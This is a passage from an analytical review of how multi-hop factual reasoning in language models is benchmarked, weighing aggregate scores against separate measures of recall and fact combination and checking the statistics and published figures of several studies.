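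Post-training could change how much a model relies on the documents. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) measures this reliance separately from accuracy. It changes the part of a document on which the answer depends and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly, before and after a form of distillation in which the student model learns from its own attempts. As the title indicates, the student can answer more questions correctly after distillation while its answers respond less to the evidence.

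### What the safeguards cost

Most developers do not disclose their training data, so a filter for shared documents can only approximate what a model was trained on. The 4.8 billion documents used for SOCRATES are a large sample, but the training data for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may include text outside it, such as synthetic text that joins facts no person would have written together. OLMo allows an exact check, but it is a much weaker model.

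Filtering also narrows what the benchmark covers. SOCRATES kept roughly 7% of its candidate questions, and nearly all of those have a year as the bridge entity. More than 60% ask about the Nobel Prize in Literature or another prize in someone's year of birth. It has no comparison questions, because a yes-or-no answer is too easy to guess, and no questions with more than two steps. A model's score of 8% on this set is a poor estimate of how often it combines facts on the questions people ask, because those questions tend to concern things that appear together in text, and the filter removes questions about things that share a document.

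Several of the experiments described earlier use invented facts. This avoids the problem of unknown training data, but the results are less informative about facts that a model picked up naturally. Editing real documents is a compromise. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces familiar entities with fictitious ones while keeping the document's structure and the reasoning path the same. Each replacement has to be of a suitable kind. For example, a newspaper can't replace a university in a passage about someone's degree, because newspapers don't award degrees.

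Edits can introduce shortcuts, as Han and colleagues showed with a related task. A system sees two versions of the passages for a HotpotQA question, one intact and one in which the bridge entity has been swapped for another name in the later passage, so that the chain no longer connects. It has to score the intact version higher. Eleven systems succeeded on between 73% and 99.8% of 2,214 pairs, counting ties as half. A simple scorer that measured only how probable each passage's text was, taking each passage separately, succeeded on 99.7%. It could not follow the chain between passages, but the swapped name made the edited passage less probable. Deleting a passage instead of editing it leaves an even more obvious trace. On MuSiQue, a classifier that used only surface features such as length and word overlap could identify the incomplete set 92% of the time. These tasks involve judging whether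 the evidence is complete, not answering questions, but the same traces may also change a model's answers.

A clean benchmark may not stay clean. Yang, Kassner and colleagues left the names out of the example questions in their paper to keep the text from leaking into training data, but anyone can download the full dataset, including the names and answers.

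## The view that an overall score is enough

Someone who asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death wants the answer "radon". If the model names another element, that person hardly cares whether the error was in Tesla's age or in which element has atomic number 86. On this view, an aggregate score already measures what users get, and breaking it down is worthwhile only if the result would change what somebody does.

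An overall score may be a mixture, but breaking it down also requires many more questions and gives less precise results. Yu and colleagues' benchmark has 390 questions, but their protocol needs 3,196 because it adds 2,490 sub-questions and 316 reworded questions about single facts. Qwen3-8B passed both gates on fewer than 100 of the 390. A failure rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points when it comes from 390 questions, 5 points from 100, and 15 points from the 11 that Qwen3-8B had left at depth 8.

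Most current models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. On one hard set of questions, described earlier, this eliminated most of GPT-4o's errors. If written reasoning prevents most failures to combine facts, then a separate measure of those failures mainly covers models answering without it, which few users encounter.

### One factor behind most benchmark scores

Factor analysis gives this view some statistical support. It is a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could account for the scores of many models on many tests. If models that do well on one test also do well on the others, a single quantity will account for most of the differences between models.

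Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, comes closest to concluding that one number is enough. Its Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into a single figure. The method behind it, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and benchmarks on one scale, much as item response theory does in educational testing. In a common version of that theory, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

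$$
P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \delta)}}
$$

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With α at 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model one unit above it has a 73% chance.

Under this formula, two models with the same θ are equally likely to answer any given question correctly. The formula therefore can't describe the invented models X and Y from the first section, which had nearly equal scores although one was better at recalling facts and the other at combining them. If one number per model fits real results well, pairs like X and Y should be uncommon.

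An overall index does fit benchmark results fairly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index closely predicts models' scores on individual benchmarks, and that the largest factor in the underlying data accounts for about half of the variance in scores between models. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* page puts the median rank correlation between two benchmarks at 0.73, where 1 means they rank the models identically. The median for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, differed by only 0.11 from the median for pairs from different categories.

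Other analyses find an even stronger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, code and science. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises an earlier study that found 65.6%. These percentages depend heavily on which models and tests are included, so the differences between them don't mean much.

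People who find this factor disagree about what it implies. Haznitrama and colleagues treat it as a fault in the benchmarks. They think many benchmarks measure the same thing, and they call for separate tests of basic abilities. On one of their own tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, models' scores had almost no correlation with their average on standard benchmarks (0.09), though they tested at most ten models.

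Krakauer points out that part of the factor arises because newer models are better at everything. Removing the trend in release dates lowered its share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Among models released since September 2024, on a set of four tests, its share was only 64%. A second factor seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from breadth of recall, which is close to the distinction an aggregate multi-hop score hides. But this last analysis included only four models, which can't produce more than three factors, so the largest would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

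Epoch AI has doubts of its own. After removing the general factor, its analysis found a weaker second one, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. A high score on this factor reflected strength in tasks where a model acts as an agent and weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark results look much the same in either world, but in the contingent world, a developer who worked only on recall would improve only recall.

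The main weakness of the statistical argument is that it can't show which ability changed when a single model is trained further. Suppose that larger and newer models tend to recall more facts and combine them better. Across a hundred such models, one number would account for nearly all of the differences in both abilities. If a developer then trained one of these models on trivia and improved only its recall, the analysis of the hundred models wouldn't reveal that. Ma and Hewitt ran training of roughly this kind, and their model's HotpotQA score rose.

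The practical case for a few numbers is stronger. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They could then ask a new model 16 selected questions and predict its accuracy on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with an average error of less than seven percentage points.

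That reduction is impressive, but it supports using a single score less than it first appears to. The best method estimated several abilities for each model and predicted better than a version that estimated only one. It also used other models' results on the 112 tasks to estimate how hard each question was, so it could not have predicted results on a kind of test that no model had taken. Its average error of nearly seven points is also larger than many of the gains that developers report from post-training.

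### Failures that disappear with written reasoning

In the main experiment by Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B could write only one to four sentences before answering. They then reran the benchmark with its thinking mode on, which let it write up to about 16,000 tokens first.

| | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier failures that thinking mode corrected | 13 of 18 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 4 |
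| Residual failure, standard mode | 55.3% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Residual failure, thinking mode | 28.6% | 18.8% | 23.1% |

(The paper's discussion of thinking mode gives slightly different standard rates, 56.8% at depth 4 and 92.3% at depth 8.) Thinking mode corrected 23 of 32 failures, and the failure rate no longer rose steadily with the number of events. This is part of the paper's evidence for the view that limited computation causes many of the failures. With thinking mode on, much of the composition collapse that gives the paper its title does not occur.

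The 32 failures are only some of the failures, though. The paper's breakdown by task implies 25 failures at depth 4 in standard mode, not 18. Thinking mode also lowered the model's stability on single dates from 87.7% to 82.3%, although written reasoning usually helps recall. Some questions therefore probably stopped passing the gates and dropped out of the comparison, but a user would still care about them. A user would most need to know the share of all 390 questions that the model answers correctly in each mode, which the recovery counts don't provide.

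The improvement was also very uneven. With thinking mode on, the model failed only 4.0% of ranking questions, which had been the hardest type in standard mode, but it still failed 53.1% of successor questions. Yu and colleagues infer that some kinds of question remain hard even with long reasoning.

Flawed questions may explain some of the failures. The paper's example of a successor question asks which of four events happened after the signing of Magna Carta in 1215. Two of them did, the Black Death and the invention of the printing press. If the reference answer names only one, a model that reasons carefully and lists both could be marked wrong. Ranking questions can't have this fault because they have a single correct order. Whatever the cause, the overall failure rate of 19% to 29% doesn't show that the model almost always gets one type of question right and gets another wrong half the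 time.

Written reasoning helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct less, which has no thinking mode. When Yu and colleagues told the model to work step by step, its residual failure fell from 69.8% to 39.3% at depth 4, but only from 78.9% to 68.8% at depth 6. Across all depths, it still failed 43.2% of the questions that passed the gates. How much of the problem disappears in normal use therefore depends on the model, and probably on whether its developers trained it to reason at length.

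### Combining facts without writing

Written reasoning takes time and costs money, so some applications omit it. The LessWrong post with the question about Tesla and radon measured how well models combine facts when they have to answer immediately.

Its questions start with a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, someone's age at death, or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. A template then uses that number in a second question, such as which element has that atomic number, which state was the nth to join the union, or who won a certain award in the year 1900 plus the number. Further templates add a third or fourth step. One three-step question, which Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly, asks for the flower of the state whose position in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the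 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

Several precautions make lucky answers unlikely. Each template has many possible answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%. The steps also link facts that people have little reason to mention together. And the questions avoid phrases such as "the 17th US president", which is almost a name for Andrew Johnson, so a question containing it has one fewer real step than it seems to.

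In some runs, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question as filler, much like the repeated "Let me think." in *Thinking to Recall*.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much as adding filler. Both results fit the evidence from Yu and colleagues that many failures come from too little computation. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. There is a small extra risk that the Gemini figures are too high, because hidden reasoning could have gone undetected. Google's interface has no switch to turn reasoning off, so the tester had to start the model's answer for it and count any response with visible reasoning as wrong.

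Gemini 3 Pro is no longer Google's best model, and its successors are probably even better at reasoning without written steps. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that base models that predict text better also reason better without written steps, and draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. In smaller models, however, of up to 8 billion parameters, Allen-Zhu tried several other architectures and wordings, and none made two-step answers reliable.

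The rise from 9.7% to 60% supports the view that the problem will fade, but both percentages are overall scores, so they don't show what improved. One variation of the LessWrong tests used a subset of two-step questions about better-known facts. Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, which cut Gemini's lead from 29 points to one.

The post's tentative explanation is that Gemini is much better at remembering obscure award winners. If that is right, most of its lead on the full set came from recall, and the two models are about equally good at combining facts they know well. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the worked examples in the prompt changed along with the questions and may account for some of the shift. Still, readers could not have inferred this explanation from the overall scores of 60% and 31% alone.

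A second comparison separates two models that look alike. It begins with parallel questions that ask for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium plus Leonhard Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). A harder version adds a serial step by asking which element has the sum as its atomic number. For example, Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube is 82, the atomic number of lead.

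| Model | Sum of two facts | Element whose number is the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | 7.3% |

On sums, the two models are about three points apart. When the question adds one more lookup, in a table that both models can surely recall, the gap grows to almost 29 points. The harder set doesn't use atomic numbers as starting facts, so the two columns aren't perfectly matched, but atomic-number sums were about as difficult as the others. A benchmark made up of sums would have scored the models as nearly equal. One with equal numbers of both kinds of question would have given them 62.5% and 46.5%, without showing that almost all of the difference came from half of the questions.

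Opus 4.5 can follow a chain of lookups when it doesn't have to remember the facts. When the prompt included tables of all the possible facts for each step, and repeated both the problem and the tables, it answered every two-step and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Detkov and colleagues found the same contrast between facts in the prompt and facts in memory. The model's 7.3% score would badly mislead someone planning to connect it to a database.

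### Right once and right every time

A typical overall score also comes from one attempt at each question, so it can't show whether a model always fails the same questions or fails at random. Suppose two models each score 97%. One always fails the same 3% of questions, and the other has a 3% chance of failing any question on each attempt. If a tester asks every question four times, the first model will be right all four times on 97% of them and the second on only 88.5%.

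*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, arranged in families of four closely related versions. One question shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to answer every version in a family correctly across repeated attempts. They could solve every family some of the time, so the shortfall reflects inconsistency more than missing ability. For the weakest model, the difference between sometimes and always succeeding was 80 percentage points.

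These figures are weak evidence of how often models fail on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts and the failure would strike people as absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the models were presumably more reliable on text. The benchmark also isn't designed to test whether models can recall and combine facts. The closest evidence on factual questions comes from Faghih and colleagues, who found that rewording can change many individual verdicts while barely changing average accuracy.

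Kelly and colleagues argue that automated workflows and critical tasks need models that succeed every time. Someone who reads each answer and can ask again may be content with a good average, but a company that processes thousands of documents without anyone checking the results needs to know how consistent the answers are. The company could learn this from another overall score, the share of questions answered correctly on every attempt, without finding out whether the errors come from recall or from combining facts. Humanity's First Exam is therefore a good argument against relying on one attempt, but it offers little support for breaking scores down by type of error.

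### Choosing a system and explaining a gain

An overall score is enough for choosing between systems if the test closely matches the job. Suppose a law firm wants a tool to answer questions that draw on two or more of its documents. It can collect 500 real questions, run each tool with the documents and reasoning settings it would use in practice, have a lawyer mark the answers, and buy the tool that scores highest. The firm doesn't need to know why one tool did better. But it shouldn't read much into a small lead, because with scores near 80%, a difference of less than about five points could easily be chance.

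If a model's next version has an overall score six points higher, its developer can't tell from the score alone what improved or which change to repeat.

The score also can't be trusted once the setting changes. Suppose a company tests Qwen3-8B on ranking questions with thinking mode on and finds that it answers 96% of the questions correctly when it can recall the dates. The company then switches thinking mode off to save money. In standard mode, the model failed between 83% and 100% of such questions, depending on the number of events, even though it could still recall every date.

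## Can knowing facts and combining them be measured separately?

That company would have seen the problem if it had separate scores for recalling and combining facts, as long as each score measured what it was supposed to. Yu and colleagues designed their double-gate protocol to provide such scores. How well it works depends on which questions the gates keep, why a model fails a gate, and how small errors affect results on long questions.

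### Gates choose the questions

Two hypothetical models, P and Q, are equally good at combining facts. A benchmark has 50 easy questions, about famous events that are centuries apart, and 50 hard ones, about obscure events that are close together. When they know the facts, both models fail 10% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones. P knows all the facts, while Q knows the facts for every easy question but for only 10 of the hard ones.

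| | Easy questions kept | Hard questions kept | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50 | 50 | 5 + 30 = 35 | 35% |
| Model Q | 50 | 10 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 18% |
| Model P on Q's questions | 50 | 10 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 18% |

Q seems nearly twice as good at combining facts, but only because it recalls fewer of them. The difference disappears when both models are tested on the same 60 questions.

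Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive an exact expression for this kind of distortion. For the example here, let F be 1 if the model would fail to combine the facts in a question and 0 otherwise, and let G be 1 if the question passes the gates. Then

$$
P(F=1 \mid G=1) - P(F=1) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(F, G)}{P(G=1)}
$$

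The covariance is negative when the questions on which Q passes the gates tend to be the easier ones. Q passes the gates on 60% of questions, and on 11% of all questions it passes them but then fails. It would fail 35% of all questions if it knew every fact. The covariance is therefore 0.11 − 0.35 × 0.60 = −0.10. Dividing by 0.60 gives −16.7 points, the gap between that 35% and Q's 18.3% failure rate on the questions where it passes the gates.

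Pan and Pan measured the effect of a different filter, which keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly. They altered arithmetic problems and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. GLM-5.3's rate of correct changes was 7.4 points higher on the problems it had originally answered correctly than on all 1,000 problems. Pan and Pan could measure this distortion because a program computed the right answer to every altered problem. In a closed-book test of facts, nobody can observe how well Q would combine dates that it doesn't know, so a tester can't correct Q's score in this way.

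A tester can compare models on only the questions for which all of them know both facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues did this, and they call comparisons based on different subsets misleading. On the shared questions, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 points without written reasoning, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Biran and colleagues selected a separate set of questions for each model. That suited their purpose of finding out why a given model fails, but it would be a poor basis for ranking models.

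Post-training can also change which questions a model answers, and therefore which questions its score covers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports an example with questions that have no right answer but invite a stereotyped one. After safety training, the model stopped answering most of these questions, including 827 that it had previously answered with a stereotype. It still gave 535 stereotyped answers, 517 of them to questions it had also answered with a stereotype before. The stereotyped share of its answers rose from 86% to 93%, which looks like a step backwards. But of the questions it answered before or after training, it answered only 35% both times, so the two percentages describe largely different questions.

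### The 47-point gap on other questions

The headline comparison by Yu and colleagues, a 47-point gap between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 on two-event questions, has this weakness. Of the 30 such questions, Qwen3 passed the gates on 17 and DeepHermes on 19, so the two sets may share as few as six questions. All nine of DeepHermes's failures could be on questions on which Qwen3 didn't pass the gates. That would be quite a coincidence, but the published totals don't rule it out.

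Yu and colleagues ran a better comparison in an appendix. They started with 350 facts in four wordings each. Qwen2.5-7B had 194 stable facts, Mistral-7B 202 and Qwen3-8B 220, but only 113 were stable for all three. They built 360 short questions from those 113 facts and gave every question to all three models. They also tried a mixed-domain set, which adds scientific facts to the historical ones, and a harder set of short questions about dates. The table gives the failure rates.

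| Question set | Same questions for all? | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | DeepHermes-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-event questions in the main benchmark | no | 0% | 12.0% | 25.0% | 47.4% |
| 360 questions from shared facts | yes | 0% | 10.8% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| Mixed domains | no | 21.0% | 26.5% | 32.5% | 23.9% |
| Harder short questions | no | 3.4% | 50.4% | 47.9% | 40.2% |

Qwen3 outscores DeepHermes by 47, 16, 3 or 37 points, depending on the questions, so no single number describes the gap.

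The shared-fact result is the most informative, except for DeepHermes. Yu and colleagues screened the facts on the other three models, so some of DeepHermes's 59 failures may involve facts it doesn't reliably know. The screening showed that the other three knew every fact, but Qwen2.5 still failed 39 of the 360 questions and Mistral failed 60, while Qwen3 failed none. This is good evidence that models can know the same facts and still differ in how they use them. Qwen2.5 and Mistral trail Qwen3 by 11 and 17 percentage points, far less than 47.

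The mixed-domain result is weaker. Qwen3 failed 21 of 100 questions and DeepHermes 21 of 88, and a difference of three points between samples of that size could easily be chance. DeepHermes also moves from last place to second, although Yu and colleagues say the set preserves the order of the models. They warn that some of the facts Gemini 2.5 Flash generated are unreliable. Qwen3 was marked wrong for naming Yuri Gagarin's flight as an event between Sputnik 1 and the moon landing, although that answer is correct.

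They wrote the harder set because Qwen3 had made no errors on the shared-fact questions. The large gap appeared again on the harder set, so it isn't just an accident of the 30 two-event questions. But each model was again scored on its own selection of questions (88 of the 160 for Qwen3), and without a shared set we can't tell how much of the 37 points comes from selection.

### What 17 questions can show

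The usual standard error of a percentage is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
$$

where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of questions. For Qwen3's 0 failures out of 17, this gives zero, as if 17 questions had established that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this method performs badly on small benchmarks. The bootstrap, which Yu and colleagues used for their failure curves, has the same problem. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results, and if all 17 results are successes, every new sample will be too.

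Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which works well near 0% and 100%. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is more conservative. For Qwen3's 0 failures out of 17, it runs from 0% to about 20%, because a model with a true failure rate of 19.5% would still answer all 17 questions correctly 2.5% of the time. For DeepHermes's 9 failures out of 19, it runs from about 24% to 71%.

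These intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the two models were equally likely to fail, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 800 comparisons. The size of the gap is far less certain, since combining the Wilson intervals for the two models gives a range of roughly 20 to 68 points.

Even that range is probably too narrow, because it treats the questions as independent. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of several questions about one passage, where a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Questions that share a historical event have a similar problem. The 360 shared-fact questions use each of the 113 facts more than six times on average, so they provide less information than 360 unrelated questions would.

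### Failing a gate because of the prompt

A model that fails a gate may know the facts but not answer in the required form. That probably explains why the base model Llama-3-8B scored 0.0% on stability when Yu and colleagues prompted it in a chat format and told it to put its reasoning and answer inside tags.

Meta's model card for Llama 3 reports that the same base model scored 78.5% on TriviaQA when the prompt contained five worked examples. TriviaQA's questions are different, but such a high score on general knowledge makes the 0.0% weak evidence that the model lacks the facts. The 0.0% also can't support the conclusion that post-training supplied them.

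*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) reports a similar contrast within one set of questions. OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, solved 0.08% of grade-school mathematics problems when the prompt only described a tagged format, and 18.3% when it also included three examples. Without examples, 63% of the model's responses had the right tags, but many contained nonsense or repeated the question.

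Giving a base model examples doesn't always make it fair to compare it with its instruction-tuned version. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), examples raised the accuracy of the base version of Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 points, which brought it much closer to the instruction-tuned version. But the base model still followed the required format of numbered steps at most 22% of the time. The paper concludes that comparing the two versions mixes the effect of instruction tuning with the ability to produce the format.

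Solved examples in the prompt can even lower accuracy. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B two solved science questions before the question it had to answer. With one prompt wording, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 36.6% when the examples were part of the same message. Accuracy was 89.5% when the same examples appeared as earlier turns of a conversation.

Small differences in stability are hard to interpret for the same reason. Yu and colleagues treat two models as having matching knowledge if their stability differs by less than two points. But *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that rewording the correct options in multiple-choice questions could produce gaps of more than six points between models trained on the same knowledge. Two models that meet the two-point threshold under one set of wordings may therefore still differ in knowledge, and a six-point gap may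 come from the wording.

The prompt also affects the model's answers after the gates have been applied. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same 122 questions with the standard, answer-only and plain-text prompts. The model gave the same final answer under all three prompts for only 24 questions, or about 20%. Its answers under the standard and answer-only prompts matched for 32% of questions.

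Many of the changes were refusals, which made up more than half of the model's failures with the plain-text prompt. Refusing to answer and comparing two dates wrongly are different failures, but both count as residual composition failures. The model had also passed the single-fact checks in the standard format, so it is unknown whether it would have passed them in plain text.

For post-trained models, at least, a further test suggests that the gates do respond to knowledge. Yu and colleagues repeated the checks with 31 events from November 2024 or later, which they say is after the training cutoff of every model tested. Stability fell from between 79% and 90% to between 7% and 33%, and no multi-hop question passed both gates. (A score of 33% for facts that a model can't know seems high. The marking guidelines accept a year that is off by one, so guessing a recent year would often succeed.)

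### When the facts are in the prompt

To check whether poor recall caused the failures, Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 165 questions about invented people, objects and quantities, and supplied every fact it needed. They report that the model answered all the sub-questions correctly in 36 cases, but failed the full question in 88.9% of those cases. They conclude that this rules out recall as the main explanation for composition collapse.

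However, the published figures conflict. The table below converts the reported accuracy on full questions into numbers of questions. The last column gives the largest number of failures compatible with that accuracy.

| Task | Questions | Full question right | All sub-questions right | Reported failures among those | Most failures possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship, mother's line | 33 | 24 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
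| Kinship, father's line | 33 | 26 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Numerical | 33 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spatial, eastward | 33 | 32 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Spatial, northward | 33 | 31 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 165 | 113 | 36 | 28, printed as 32 | 19 |

The model answered 32 of 33 eastward spatial questions correctly (97%), so it can't also have failed 11 of 12 questions from the same set. The failures for the five tasks add up to 28 of 36 (78%), not the printed 32. If the accuracy figures are correct, the model failed at most 19 of the 36 questions (53%).

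The paper may have printed successes as failures for the kinship and spatial tasks. If so, the model failed 9 of the 36 questions, or 25%, which is compatible with its accuracy. Only the original records could confirm this guess. As printed, the figures can't show that recall is unimportant.

The same test raises doubts about the sub-question gate. The prompt contained every fact, yet the model passed this gate on only 36 of 165 questions. On the spatial tasks, it got 63 of 66 full questions right but passed the gate on only 18, so the gate excluded at least 45 questions that the model answered correctly. Either the model found a way to answer without the supplied facts, or it failed sub-questions for some reason other than missing information. If the second explanation is right, the gate in the closed-book test may also exclude questions whose facts the model has.

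The results from Detkov and colleagues described earlier are better evidence about the role of recall, because their much larger models combined two facts without error when the prompt supplied them.

### Small errors over many steps

Failure rates would rise with the number of facts even if every step were equally reliable, so the rise alone isn't evidence that models can't handle long chains. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, a two-step question succeeds 81% of the time, a four-step question 66%, and an eight-step question 43%. Yu and colleagues use this arithmetic for recall, but not for the full questions. They estimate that DeepHermes, with a stability of 88%, has about a 77% chance of having two stable facts for a question.

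It takes little work to do so. Suppose a question at depth *d* succeeds with probability *p* to the power *d*, and choose *p* for each model to match its failure rate at depth 4. The same *p* then predicts the failure rates at depths 6 and 8. (Depth 2 is a separate, easier task, so it isn't useful here.)

| Model | Depth 4, observed | Depth 6, predicted | Depth 6, observed | Depth 8, predicted | Depth 8, observed |
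|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 70.1% | 78.9% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.8% | 83.4% | 78.9% | 90.9% | 81.1% |
| DeepHermes-3 | 61.9% | 76.5% | 73.1% | 85.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55.6% | 70.4% | 66.7% | 80.3% | too few questions |

At depth 6, all four predictions are within nine points of the observed rate, and three of the models failed less often than predicted. At depth 8, Qwen2.5 again did better than predicted. Qwen3 and DeepHermes did worse, failing all of their 11 and 15 questions respectively, but each had about a 9% chance of doing so even if the predictions were right. The predictions are crude, because some tasks need more dates than their depth suggests and different tasks need different numbers of comparisons. Still, the increase in failures from depth 4 to depth 8 is little evidence of a special deficit that appears only in long chains.

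A constant error rate doesn't show whether the model is failing to recall facts or failing to combine them. If a model recalls each date 97% of the time in the middle of a long question and compares the dates perfectly, it will still fail 22% of questions with eight dates. The gates can't rule this out. Each fact has to pass four rewordings and one sub-question, but a fact that the model recalls only 90% of the time will pass all five checks 59% of the time.

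Recall is unlikely to explain all the errors, though. The fitted values of *p* are between 74% and 82%. If every error came from recall, models that had just given each date correctly five times would have to fail to recall it about a fifth to a quarter of the time once it was part of a longer question. Some failures of this kind are plausible, but this rate is high enough that the errors probably also include mistakes in comparing the dates and correct answers that the automatic marker rejected.

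### What a sound measure needs

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, with the help of 29 experts, for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. The review found that 61.2% of the benchmarks defined that ability as a composite of several parts, and it recommends measuring such parts separately. If a test needs knowledge that it isn't meant to measure, the tester should check that knowledge first and adjust the scores, so that ignorance doesn't count as a failure of reasoning.

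Yu and colleagues follow this advice more closely than most work on multi-hop questions. Their protocol does less well on two other recommendations, testing how format requirements affect performance and using enough questions for the comparison. Their format test shows a large effect, but on only one model, and some of their main conclusions rest on fewer than 20 questions. This problem is common, as only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

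Better experiments could settle much of the disagreement:

- Use the same questions for every model. The facts should be stable in all the models under comparison, including the versions before and after post-training. Testers should build questions from those facts, as Yu and colleagues did with their 113, because few existing questions will survive the filter. With 113 of 350 facts available, only about one random pair in ten would qualify.
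- Find a format that each model can follow. Base models will usually need examples. The checks on single facts and the full questions should use the same format, and testers should repeat both in at least one other format and count refusals separately.
- Ask enough questions. To distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 20% one reliably takes about 200 independent questions per model, and more if the questions share facts.
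- Predict the results for long questions from the error rates on short ones of the same type. Only failures beyond that prediction would be evidence of a separate problem with length.
- Ask every question both with and without the facts in the prompt, and publish the result for each question so that others can check the totals.

The last comparison would separate the two abilities best. Suppose a model has passed the checks on every date, and it answers 60% of ranking questions correctly from memory but 85% when the prompt states the dates. The 15% of questions it still gets wrong can't be explained by missing facts. The 25-point difference is the accuracy the model loses when it has to recall the dates while answering, which checks on single facts can't measure.

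## Does post-training improve recall or combination?

Post-training can improve either recall or combination, and the content of the training questions seems to matter as much as the training method. The most informative experiments limit what a model could learn from those questions. A model trained only on questions about invented people can't pick up real facts, and a model trained only to give immediate answers to single-fact questions gets no practice at combining facts. Most of these experiments use GRPO, an outcome-based reinforcement learning algorithm in which a model attempts each question several times and the training favours attempts that score better than the others.

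### Practice on invented worlds

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, trained four models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on computer-generated questions. One generator, PhantomWiki, writes an article about each of 25 fictional people. The prompt contains all 25 articles and a question such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The researchers then tested the models on 500 real questions from each of five benchmarks, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue, also with the documents in the prompt.

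After training on 10,000 PhantomWiki questions, Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, had F1 scores 56% to 131% higher than before, depending on the benchmark. None of this improvement can come from learning real facts. It could come from learning to format answers, so Kabra and colleagues also trained each model with a reward only for putting its answer between the right tags. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's F1 on HotpotQA from 0.02 to 0.43, so much of that model's gain in the main experiment may come from formatting. Qwen3-0.6B's F1 rose only from 0.36 to 0.38.

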